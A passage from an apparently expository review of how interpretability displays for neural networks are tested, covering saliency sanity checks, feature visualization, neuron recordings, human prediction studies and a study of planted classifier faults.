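The result for guided backpropagation fits Nie and colleagues' proof that the method partly recovers the image. The result in the last row has a simpler cause, since both methods there multiply by the pixel values. Suppose four pixels have values (0, 0, 10, 10), and two networks have gradients (0.3, −0.8, 0.5, −0.2) and (−0.6, 0.1, −0.4, 0.7). The products are (0, 0, 5, −2) and (0, 0, −4, 7). The nonzero products have opposite signs in the two maps, but both maps are blank where the image is black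 and large in absolute value where it is bright. A viewer who sees only absolute values would recognize the object in both.

The basic rule of relevance propagation is equivalent to gradient × input, so the two should behave the same way. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows a relevance map in which a bird's outline remains visible after several blocks of the network are randomized. Making the classes compete for each pixel removed much of the outline.

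Even a plain gradient can trace outlines without any training. Adebayo and colleagues considered a network that slides a single 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it are active. In a flat region they are all active or all inactive, so the gradient is the same everywhere, but near an edge both the pattern and the gradient change. The network therefore works as an edge detector whatever its filter is. An ordinary edge detector, which involves no network, also produces pictures much like those from guided backpropagation.

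Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they got more than 95% of the training images right, which they could do only by memorizing them. This test takes more computation because it requires training a second network. The gradient and Grad-CAM displays differed substantially from those of a properly trained network. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit, and an analyst could easily have mistaken the gradient × input maps for legitimate ones.

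### Disputes about the randomization test

Some of the failures depend on how researchers carry out the test. According to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly showed in 2018 that integrated gradients passes if the comparison keeps the signs. That comparison is fairer for a method whose signs carry meaning.

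Comparing the heatmaps of a trained network and a random one is less informative for some images than for others. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so both networks may respond to the digit, and a correct heatmap would mark it in both cases. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from that of a random network. In one task, each image joined small photographs from two groups, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from the first group determined the label. After training, both the gradient and guided backpropagation marked only the espresso. With a random network, or one not yet trained on this task, they marked both halves.

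So guided backpropagation does depend on the weights to some extent. Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks rather than different outputs of the same network, so their result is compatible with Nie and colleagues' finding that the display hardly changes with the class. They also judged the maps by looking at examples rather than by measuring them.

Binder and colleagues raised a different objection, which is that a useless display can get the best score. Structural similarity, one of the usual measures, contains the factor

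$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of two maps within a small patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. If both maps are independent random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the score, which counts as a perfect pass. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave rather like noise, so they have an advantage that has nothing to do with explaining the network.

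Randomizing only the upper layers also leaves a lot unchanged. If the trained lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can respond to it either, so a faithful map leaves the lake dark before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to remain important. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, each activation in the strong group is at least ten times as large as any in the weak group, and all of them get random weights. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group has at most about a 3% chance of matching it. In ResNet-34, randomizing a single layer left the thousand class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, because skip connections carry activations around that layer, so a faithful map shouldn't change much either.

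These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change, but they don't explain why the maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed when the network had no trained layers left.

Binder and colleagues also compared the methods by replacing the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies and measuring how far the network's prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation did much better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. Several of the researchers had helped develop relevance propagation, though that doesn't invalidate the measurements. It matters more that blurring the most detailed parts of an object may well lower the prediction no matter how someone chose them, so a map of edges might also do well on this test.

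They conclude that the randomization test should give only a yes or no answer, which seems right. A display that stays the same when every weight is randomized gives no information about training, at least on those images, but one that changes still has to pass other tests. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also treats passing the test as necessary but not sufficient.

The same comparison works for almost any kind of finding. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends treating a randomized network as the null hypothesis, so that a finding counts only if it is stronger in the trained network than in the randomized one. For probes, this eliminated some false discoveries and made many effects considerably smaller. Other comparisons rule out different explanations, and they include randomizing one block, rotating the activations as Bau and colleagues did, and using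 a partly trained network.

### Following a synthetic image through the layers

Randomizing the weights is a less informative test for activation maximization, because the method follows the gradient of whatever network it is given. The image will change with the weights, but it may still excite the unit in a way that photographs never do. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) therefore checks whether a synthetic image activates the same units as photographs as it passes through the network.

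They chose class outputs of Inception-V1, another name for GoogLeNet, because everyone knows what a class output should respond to. If a picture for "cat" shows what makes the network recognize cats, it should activate many of the units that photographs of cats activate. In each layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations for two images, and averaged it over three kinds of pairs: two photographs of the same class ($s_{\text{same}}$), photographs of different classes ($s_{\text{diff}}$), and a photograph with a synthetic image for its class ($s_{\text{syn}}$). The normalized similarity is

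$$\frac{s_{\text{syn}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}$$

The score is 1 if the synthetic image resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a photograph of something else does. For example, averages of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 would give a score of 0.2.

Comparing all classes would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so they used ten random classes with ten synthetic images each, and compared only a sample of the possible pairs. They made the images with the method from *Feature Visualization* and covered 138 layers and sublayers. In roughly the first two thirds of the network, the score was close to 0. In these layers, a synthetic cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of pizzas or aeroplanes were. The score rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave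 the same result.

Low scores in the earliest layers are not very worrying, because those layers respond to edges and colours, and a picture could show the right object in unusual colours. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, but point out that the scores were also low in middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects. A picture that shows which parts matter should at least activate those units.

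To test whether any unusual image would fail, they recalculated the two baselines with photographs from other collections, including one that contains none of the classes the network was trained on. Pairs of photographs from the same class in these collections were still much more similar to each other than photographs were to synthetic images, except in the last few layers. Ordinary differences between photo collections therefore don't explain why the synthetic images fail.

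This is strong evidence that these pictures and photographs excite class outputs largely by different routes through the network. Geirhos and colleagues conclude more broadly that feature visualization doesn't explain how networks process natural images. The experiment tested only class outputs, in one network and with one method, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of a hidden unit in an early layer, where the routes have fewer layers in which to differ. To repeat the experiment on a hidden unit, a researcher could use the unit's top dataset examples in place of photographs of a class.

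The prior can also raise a display's score without making the display more faithful to the unit. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) uses a related measure, the distance in a network's intermediate layers between synthetic images and photographs of the class. It warns that methods with learned priors inevitably do well on this measure. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network trained on photographs of cows in meadows. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check but mislead the viewer about what the unit responds to. They recommend using synthetic images to form hypotheses but not to confirm them. They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter its displays without changing how it behaves on ordinary images.

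### What the highest and lowest points reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what activation maximization could guarantee if it always found the inputs with the highest and lowest activation and reported both values. If we predict the activation on a new input by guessing halfway between these values, the error is at most half the range. Their main theorem is that, for neural networks in general, no other way of using the display guarantees a smaller error.

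Two functions on the interval from 0 to 1 show why. Both start at 0, rise all the way and end at 1:

$$f_1(x) = 9x - \tfrac{80}{9}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.1)$$
$$f_2(x) = \tfrac{1}{9}x + \tfrac{80}{9}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.9)$$

| Input | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1 |
| $f_2$ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 1 |

The first function rises almost entirely near 0, and the second almost entirely near 1. Their lowest and highest points are the same, so the display is the same for both. But at 0.5 the first is almost at its maximum and the second almost at its minimum. Any single prediction of the value at 0.5 is therefore wrong by at least 0.44 for one of them, and steeper jumps would bring this minimum error as close to 0.5 as one likes.

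Knowing more about the function helps surprisingly little. Geirhos and colleagues considered three levels of prediction, with these results:

| What the viewer knows about the function | Exact value? | Approximate value? | Closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No | No |
| It is a network trained to minimize its average error | No | No | No |
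| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It is piecewise affine | No | No | No |
| It is monotonic | No | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No | No |
| It is affine, with several inputs | No | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that every function in the class, apart from some special cases, has the same highest and lowest points as another function in the class, and that any rule for reading the display is wrong about at least one of the two. In the slope row, suppose a function has to climb from 0 to 1 across the interval. If its slope can't exceed 1, it must be a straight line, so the viewer knows the whole function. If its slope can reach 2, it could stay at 0 until the middle and then climb, or climb first and then stay at 1.

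The row for affine functions with several inputs seems to conflict with the fact that a first-layer filter is affine and its best patch reveals it. The results differ because the constraints on the image differ. If two pixels must each lie between 0 and 1, then $0.9x_1 + 0.1(1 - x_2)$ and $0.1x_1 + 0.9(1 - x_2)$ both have their maximum at (1, 0) and their minimum at (0, 1), but at (1, 1) their values are 0.9 and 0.1. The picture therefore shows only the sign of each weight. Limiting the image's length instead makes the picture show the weights' relative sizes too. Geirhos and colleagues note that a penalty on the image can help in the same way.

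These are worst-case results. They show that each class contains a misleading function, but not that training often produces one. People who see synthetic images predict activations better than chance, which suggests that many trained units are less misleading than the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues agree that this is possible, but argue that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which training could easily learn, and that a viewer cannot know in advance whether a given unit is misleading. How often training produces such units is an open problem.

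Synthetic images may still be useful, but the theorems show that any confidence in one has to come from something other than the image itself, such as measurements of the unit's activation between its extremes.

### Changing the input and measuring the unit

*Curve Detectors* contains an unusually thorough set of such measurements. Cammarata and colleagues separated the statement "this unit detects curves" into several claims that need different evidence. The unit must respond to curves themselves rather than something that accompanies them, respond to many kinds of curve, and have no unrelated second function. They also claimed that the ten curve units in one layer of GoogLeNet together cover all orientations.

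Synthetic images gave a first indication, since they always showed curves, even with a diversity term. But Cammarata and colleagues point out that a unit could still respond weakly to something quite different, so they looked for such responses in the photographs they had sampled from the whole range of activations.

They then rotated photographs that excite one of the units. As the curve turned away from the preferred orientation, that unit's activation fell gradually while the next unit's rose. A synthetic image therefore gives a fairly good idea of how these units respond to other orientations, which the theorems could not have guaranteed.

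With drawings, Cammarata and colleagues could change one property at a time. The units responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and it made little difference what colour the shape was or whether it was filled. They also responded to some straight edges, so any shape with an edge at the right angle might have been enough. To test this, the researchers drew corners and rounded them off step by step. A corner excited a unit when one of the corner's sides had the right orientation, but the strongest response rose with each step towards a curve. This is much better evidence that the units detect curves than a grid of clocks is, because the drawings contain nothing else that could explain the difference.

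The drawings also showed the limits of the description. Barely visible changes in orientation or curvature sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations. The units also respond to short lines at right angles to the curve, and no proposed explanation is clearly better than the others. In the following layer, a unit that seemed to detect upward curves had confusing responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle, so drawings can mislead when nobody compares them with real images.

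In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the group built a small network by hand, using the algorithm they had worked out from GoogLeNet's weights. Its artificial curve units responded to drawn curves approximately as GoogLeNet's do, across a range of radii and orientations. This shows that the group understood much of how the real units work, although the two sets of units might still respond differently to fur or foliage.

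All this took months for ten units in a fairly early layer. Cammarata and colleagues say they understood the basics at first glance, from synthetic images and dataset examples. That is encouraging for quick displays, but they chose these units partly because curves are simple and easy to draw. In recurrent networks, Lakretz and colleagues set units to zero, and Radford and colleagues held them at a fixed value. Such interventions add evidence about what the rest of the network uses a unit for.

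### Testing synthetic images on living neurons

Researchers can't compute a biological neuron's gradient or measure its response to a million photographs. Three groups nevertheless adapted activation maximization to biological neurons in 2019, and each could check the pictures it generated by showing them to an animal.

Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo recorded from V4, an intermediate area of the visual cortex, in macaques. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* describes such recordings from three monkeys, who saw 640 grey images of objects on unrelated backgrounds. The researchers used AlexNet's activations to build a model of each recording site, synthesized images that the model predicted would excite the site, and showed them to the monkeys. Each image appeared between 31 and 51 times, and the response was the average number of spikes from 70 to 170 milliseconds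 after it appeared. Many sites responded more strongly to the synthetic images than to any of the ordinary ones.

Edgar Walker and colleagues did something similar in the primary visual cortex of mice, using a procedure called an inception loop. They recorded from thousands of neurons, trained a network to predict the responses, synthesized an image for each neuron and tested it on that neuron. These images excited the neurons more than control images did, and many looked quite different from the Gabor patterns expected from textbooks. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* later applied the method with 5,100 photographs to find changes to an image that leave a neuron's response the same.

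Carlos Ponce and colleagues searched for images that excite a neuron without using a model of it. As *XDream* explains, their method combines an image generator with a search that needs no gradients. It shows the animal a set of images, keeps and recombines the codes for the images that excite the neuron most, and repeats. The generator is of the kind that Nguyen and colleagues describe. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* notes that it can also produce combinations of contours, colours and textures that don't resemble any particular object.

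These results are more impressive than the same success in an artificial network, where the ascent uses the same unit it is meant to excite. In the first two experiments, the images had to work in an animal as well as in a model, and images that exploited only the model's quirks would probably have failed in the animal. The experiments show that the pictures excite the neurons, but a picture may not describe everything a neuron responds to.

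Later recordings suggest that a single picture often doesn't fully describe a neuron's behaviour. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* reports that most neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to images with little in common. One neuron might respond to a centipede, a truck and a bridge, for example. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports that the images that most suppressed certain V4 neurons also had consistent patterns, such as a different arrangement of contours or a contrasting texture. A picture of what most excites such a neuron doesn't show what suppresses it, and the same is true of a curve detector.

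## Testing whether people can predict a unit from its display

To find out whether a synthetic image teaches people anything about a unit, researchers have to show it to people and ask a question whose answer can be checked against the network. Showing the image to a monkey tests only whether it excites a neuron. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) were apparently the first to test people in this way on hidden units, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They included ordinary photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised to find that the photographs helped people more than the synthetic images did.

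### How to run the test

The basic procedure goes like this:

1. Pick units at random from many layers, so that the result doesn't depend on anyone's taste for clear pictures.
2. For each unit, prepare reference images, which are the display under test. They might be nine synthetic images with very high activations and nine with very low ones.
3. Choose two new photographs, the queries, one of which activates the unit much more strongly than the other.
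4. Show the references and the queries together, and ask which query activates the unit more.
5. Repeat the test with other kinds of reference, and with none at all. The scores without references show how often people can answer from the queries alone.
6. Mix in catch trials with an obvious answer, for instance by using a copy of a reference image as one of the queries. People who fail these are probably not paying attention.

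Participants don't need to know what a unit is. Borowski and colleagues told lay people that the references were the "favorite images" of a computer program and asked which query would also be a favorite.

Guessing gives 50%, which makes the scores look better than they are. If a person knows the answer in a share $k$ of the trials and guesses in the rest, the expected score is

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 2s - 1$$

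If people guess at random between two choices whenever they don't know the answer, a score of 80% corresponds to knowing 60% of the answers, and 60% to knowing only 20%. These figures are rough, because people often have a hunch that is better than a random guess. Luck also matters in short tests. Someone who guesses on all 45 questions of a test has about a 2% chance of getting 30 or more right.

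### Photographs against synthetic images

The first experiment used GoogLeNet and ten people familiar with convolutional networks. The researchers drew 36 channels at random from nine levels of the network and added nine they expected to be especially easy to interpret. They made the synthetic images with the method from *Feature Visualization*, including its diversity term. People chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, and were close to chance without references. When they answered correctly with photographs, they were about 3.7 seconds faster than with synthetic images and much more often said they were very confident. They missed only two of 180 catch trials, so inattention doesn't explain the errors.

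A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, varied the number of references. Zimmermann and colleagues later repeated the first experiment online with 260 people, half of whom saw photographs and half synthetic images:

| Experiment | References | With photographs | With synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 10 people | Nine highest, nine lowest | 92% | 82% |
| Second, 23 people | Nine highest, nine lowest | 91% | 72% |
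| Second, 23 people | One highest | 73% | 65% |
| Online repeat, 260 people | As in the first | 84% | 65% |

People scored higher with photographs every time. Their scores with synthetic images varied much more between experiments, so the 82% is probably too high. Articles often present a unit with a single synthetic image, and people who saw just one scored 65%, which by the formula corresponds to knowing 30% of the answers. Adding more images, or images with very low activations, raised scores with both kinds of reference, but more so with photographs.

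The second experiment found no significant difference between ten experts and 13 lay people, but the groups were too small to rule out a modest one. How the researchers chose the units also made little difference. In the first experiment, people did slightly better on the hand-picked channels, but the difference was significant only when the analysis combined both kinds of reference. This is some evidence that published pictures are not far more readable than average, though nine hand-picked channels are too few to be sure.

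Results varied a lot between units. For one channel, only four of the ten people chose correctly with synthetic images, while nine did with photographs; for another, it was the other way round. Borowski and colleagues had the impression that the easy channels responded to clear shapes or parts of objects, and that the hard ones had very diverse references or no feature that people have a concept for. They were also often surprised that participants had chosen correctly.

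One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage as references because the queries were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a unit behaves on natural inputs, which is a good reason to use photographs as queries. But the synthetic images were also very different from the unit's normal inputs, and they activated it about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. When the researchers stopped the ascent at the activation level that photographs reach, the synthetic images showed hardly anything meaningful.

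A more important limitation is that the queries came from the two ends of the unit's range. The researchers ranked 50,000 photographs by activation and took one query from the lowest 20 and the other from roughly the highest 110. They chose these extremes to measure the best performance people could achieve. The scores therefore don't measure how well people predict the unit's response to the other 99% of photographs, and they don't conflict with Geirhos and colleagues' proof that a function's highest and lowest points don't determine its values in between. Participants could also answer correctly by recognizing the query that did not fit, and some reported doing so.

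### Predicting the effect of a covered patch

Photographs might also have done better because people could match details that don't affect the unit. If a unit responds to dogs and most of its top photographs show dogs on grass, a person can match grass with grass and answer correctly without knowing what activates the unit. Supporters of synthetic images have long argued that optimization should help here, because it adds only what raises the activation and so separates the causes from what happens to appear with them.

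Zimmermann and colleagues tested this argument with their covering task, in which the two queries are copies of one photograph with a square covering a different part of each. Matching the background doesn't help, because both copies have almost the same one. The experiment used 18 randomly chosen channels of GoogLeNet and 323 people recruited online. Each person saw only one kind of reference. The researchers excluded anyone who failed the catch trials, always clicked the same side or rushed through the instructions, and kept recruiting until they had 50 valid participants for each kind.

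Besides synthetic images and photographs, they tried a mixture of the two, and photographs in which they had blurred everything except the patch that mattered most to the unit. They also calculated how well someone would do by following a simple rule and ignoring the unit altogether:

| References or rule | Correct |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, the mixture, or blurred photographs | 66–67% |
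| No references | 60% |
| Rule: choose the copy that leaves the main object more visible | 63% |
| Rule: choose the copy whose square hides the more uniform area | 63% |

All the displays helped a little, and none was significantly better than another. Participants who saw the synthetic images scored about four percentage points higher than the better simple rules. The two researchers who designed the experiment also took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the online participants, so misunderstood instructions can't explain the low scores.

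If synthetic images isolated causes in a way that people could use, the group that saw them should have beaten the group that saw photographs. It didn't, which is fairly strong evidence against the claimed advantage, at least for this method and for viewers who get no other help. The images may still contain causal information. Each square covers 16% of the picture, often too large an area to separate a dog's eyes from its face, which is the kind of distinction synthetic images are supposed to help with. The results with blurred photographs also suggest a problem with the task, because people did no better with them even though the blurring made it almost obvious where to look. People did better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation, so some trials may have been hard because the effects were similar.

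### Supposed object detectors

In both experiments, the researchers supplied the possible answers. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, asked people to name what they saw. For each of 3,299 units in AlexNet, they made 100 synthetic images with a generator network and showed them together in a grid. Five or six people judged each grid. They said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common, and if so, which one. The last column of the table covers the units for which more than 80% of the judges said yes, and gives the share whose name fitted the photograph that activated the unit most:

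| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Name fitted the top photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34% |
| First fully connected layer | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23% |
| Class outputs | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95% |

The figures are much lower for hidden units than for outputs, which is a good reason not to generalize from studies that test only outputs. The low figures partly reflect the question, because people had to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture. The validation of Network Dissection accepted such answers, and its raters found most units in the same layer of a scene-trained AlexNet interpretable. The last column is more worrying, because people can agree on what a picture contains and still name something other than what activates the unit most.

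Gale and colleagues also looked at units that other researchers would call object detectors. Of the 60 photographs that most activate one hidden unit, 59 show a monarch butterfly. But the collection's 1,241 photographs of monarchs are spread over the unit's whole range of activation, with 72 at exactly zero. In the best case among all the hidden units they examined, at least one photograph of something else still scored higher than 92% of the monarchs. A viewer who saw only the top images would confidently predict a strong response to every monarch and would often be wrong.

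They also set the threshold that best separates monarchs from everything else, and found that over 99% of the photographs above it show something else. That figure is so high partly because monarchs make up only 0.17% of the collection. Even if a unit responded to 95% of monarchs and just 5% of other photographs, about 97% of the photographs it responded to would show something else.

Gale and colleagues also took the GoogLeNet unit with the highest Network Dissection score for "bus" and ran it on 100,000 photographs, 300 of them labelled as buses. Its average activation was about three times as high for the bus photographs as for the others, yet none of the 100 photographs that activated it most had a bus label. Some of those 100 may still contain a bus, since each photograph has only one label. Even so, someone who knew the unit only as a "bus detector" would predict its activations poorly.

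### Finding planted faults

People sometimes want a display to help them find faults in a network rather than predict one unit. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested displays for this purpose by planting 12 faults in a ResNet-50 classifier. For each fault, they trained the network to give a particular wrong answer whenever an image had a certain trigger. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network answer "bullfrog" whatever else the image showed. Four were visual styles, such as the texture of jelly beans spread over the whole image. The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which tended to make the network answer "cicada". Because the researchers knew every trigger, they could tell whether a viewer had found it.

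Casper and colleagues made pictures with nine synthesis methods and recruited 1,000 people, 100 for each method and 100 who saw the pictures from all nine. Participants saw ten pictures for each fault and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would give 12.5%. The best method averaged 49%, which is the score expected if people knew about 42% of the answers and guessed evenly on the rest. Casper and colleagues suspect that people don't always guess evenly. Participants may have scored above chance on some pictures that looked like random noise because the noise happened to resemble the right option slightly more than the others.

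The best methods came from research on adversarial examples and look for a patch that makes the network give the wrong answer when pasted into other images. The standard Fourier method from *Feature Visualization* had no convincing success, and no method helped people find the style triggers. Pictures of hidden units did worse than pictures of the faulty class output, even though the researchers had picked the ten units in the last hidden layer that raised this output most. They suggest that a trigger usually acts through a pattern of many units, and that pictures of single units add distracting features. That seems plausible, and it limits how much people can learn about a network's behaviour by looking at units one at a time.

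Training tends to make a planted trigger unusually strong, so real faults may be harder to find. But the results come from only 12 faults and depend on which wrong options people saw.

### Tests of recurrent displays

There is much less evidence about recurrent networks. No one seems to have published an experiment in which people saw a recurrent unit's coloured text and then predicted the unit's activation on a new passage. Strobelt and colleagues support their tool with case studies and feedback from users. Ming and colleagues asked their four experts about whole networks rather than units. The intended users are usually specialists. *Visualizing RNN States with Predictive Semantic Encodings*, for example, is aimed mainly at people who design or train networks.

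The closest thing to a controlled test is in *DeepSeer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023). Their tool groups the hidden states of a recurrent network into 40 clusters and draws a diagram of them, showing the words that typically lead to each cluster and arrows for the transitions. Users can also follow a sentence through the diagram and see how the network's prediction changes after each word. In the study, 14 graduate students used this tool and another 14 used LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour on similar inputs. Each student studied either a network that classified questions as sincere or insincere, or one that classified news articles by topic.

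In half an hour of exploration, the students with the diagram made 53 correct observations about their networks, compared with 21 in the LIME group. Given ten minutes to explain five of the network's mistakes, they then gave an average of 4.3 reasonable explanations, compared with 1.9 in the LIME group. One student noticed that the word "football" led the network to predict sport, but "UK" then moved it to a state associated with world news, where it got stuck. LIME scores words separately and can't show such a sequence. The students found the diagram more mentally demanding than LIME, but they took no longer with it.

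The difference is large, but the comparison favoured the diagram because LIME explains single predictions, while the students had to describe the whole network. Two of the researchers also decided which explanations were correct after inspecting the hidden states and the training data, and the diagram gives students much the same information. Even so, the study is good evidence that a map of hidden states can help people with some training find out why a network makes mistakes. It doesn't show that the students understood any unit, because nobody asked them to predict what a unit would do.

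Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, tested single features more directly. They used layer-wise relevance propagation to find the words that contribute most to each feature of a text classifier, and drew those words as a word cloud. Ten online workers judged which class each cloud suggested, and a feature scored higher when their judgements matched how the network used it. They then disabled groups of features. If people can judge features from word clouds, disabling the high-scoring ones should hurt the classifier most. In an LSTM that reads text in both directions, disabling the middle-ranked features did more harm than disabling the top-ranked ones. The clouds may therefore have misled people about which recurrent features mattered.

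A researcher could easily test this directly by showing people several passages coloured by one cell's activation, then asking them to mark where the cell turns on in an uncoloured passage. If the cell tracks quotations, moving a quotation mark in the new passage would distinguish people who understand the cell from those who only recognize dialogue.

### Better pictures, mixed displays and exploration

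Most of these experiments tested a method from 2017, so their results may not apply to newer synthetic images. MACO's pictures helped people in a version of the covering task, though only with class outputs, and most other evidence for newer methods consists of ratings that their inventors collected. The planted faults provide a more independent test. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that one team beat the 49% record by training an image generator to produce patches that fool the network. Entrants also had to guess four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), and two of the five entries got all four right.

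So better synthesis helps, at least with faults of this kind. But both successful entries compared the faulty network with one without the fault, which people looking for an unknown fault may not have. One of these entries used no pictures and produced a list of words. Another team used very weak priors to keep its pictures faithful, and found that the normal features of a class tended to hide the trigger. The style triggers remained hard to find.

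Another reply is that people should look at several displays together, as *Feature Visualization* recommends. The results so far are disappointing. In the covering task, a mix of five photographs and four synthetic images worked no better than nine of either kind. In the survey on planted faults, the people who saw pictures from all nine methods did best, but not by a significant margin. Both studies only showed people more kinds of picture, and neither measured how well people do when they form a guess from a synthetic image and then pick photographs to test it.

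The most persuasive reply is that displays are for exploration and were never meant to prove anything. Strobelt and colleagues built their passage-matching tool on this idea, and Cammarata and colleagues' work on curves also began with a glance at pictures. A forced choice between two photographs doesn't measure how well a display helps people form ideas.

But the reply holds only if somebody carries out the later tests, which took months for the curve units. A display that suggests many wrong ideas wastes that effort, so researchers should measure how useful it is for exploration too. They could give one group synthetic images and another group photographs, ask both to write down what they think each unit responds to, and count how many of the descriptions pass tests on new inputs.

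## Why some features and models are easier to understand than others

In the forced-choice tests, people could easily predict some units of GoogLeNet but could barely predict others. The display explains only part of this difference. Some networks may have clearer features than others, and single units may be the wrong thing to show.

### Larger networks are not easier to read

Newer networks might be expected to be easier to understand. A network with more units has less need to represent several features with the same unit, and networks trained on more images tend to make decisions more like people's. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some were trained on a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers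 drew about 84 random units from each network, 767 in all, and had 30 people choose between two photographs for each unit.

With photographs as references, people were right roughly 80% of the time, and their accuracy differed little between networks. No network was easier to read than GoogLeNet. ConvNeXt was slightly harder, and so were the vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and combine information across all of them instead of sliding filters over the image. Training a ResNet-50 to resist adversarial examples made its synthetic images more helpful, but photographs still helped far more.

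Even the 80% overstates how well people understand the units, because the queries again came from the extreme ends of each unit's range. For two versions of ResNet-50, the researchers repeated the test with queries from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs and almost to chance with synthetic images. The activations tapered off smoothly, so the less extreme queries probably didn't show a different kind of behaviour. Units that were easy to understand at the extremes were not reliably easy with these queries.

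### Scoring units without people

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program trained to judge how similar two images look to people. For each query $q$, let $\Delta(q)$ be its average similarity to the strongly activating references minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. The estimated chance of a correct answer is

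$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big)$$

where $q^+$ is the query that activates the unit more, $q^-$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The researchers set the constant $\alpha$ using human answers for 5% of the tested units. If $q^+$ has similarities of 0.6 and 0.3 to the two sets of references, and $q^-$ has 0.35 and 0.4, the bracket is 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.35. It is positive, so the program favours the right answer. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 such tasks.

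Average scores for whole networks correlated with people's results at 0.98. For single units the correlation was 0.80, and noise in the human answers limits any measure to about 0.82 there. The researchers also tested predictions made in advance, using the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring untested units in each of two networks. The 236 new participants found the high-scoring units easier than random units and the low-scoring units harder.

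They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Each network's average score fell between about 0.80 and 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.54). Most of the variation between networks came from their least readable units. In a ResNet-50 scored throughout training, the average score rose sharply after the first pass over the data, then declined as accuracy improved. They suspect that networks first learn simple features, such as colours, and later replace them with complex ones.

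The program measures whether the photographs that excite a unit look alike, which doesn't establish what the unit detects. Photographs of dogs look alike whether the unit responds to snouts, fur or whole dogs. Even an untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because many of its random units respond to colour. A high score is therefore a reason to look at a unit more closely, but it doesn't mean that anyone can say what the unit does.

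### Right answers by elimination

People can answer the forced choice correctly by ruling out the query that doesn't fit, and the automated score has the same weakness. To measure how much this helps, Colin and colleagues ran a control experiment in 2026 that kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, which reveal almost nothing. If people relied on understanding the feature, they should have scored about 50%. The 62 people tested on ResNet-50 scored 60.0%, and the 46 tested on the vision transformer ViT-B/32 scored 53.6%.

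Colin and colleagues subtracted these baselines from the 2023 scores and found that the order of the two networks reversed. The last row of the table divides the gain by the largest gain possible:

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Score in 2023 | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Gain, in percentage points | 23.0 | 26.4 |
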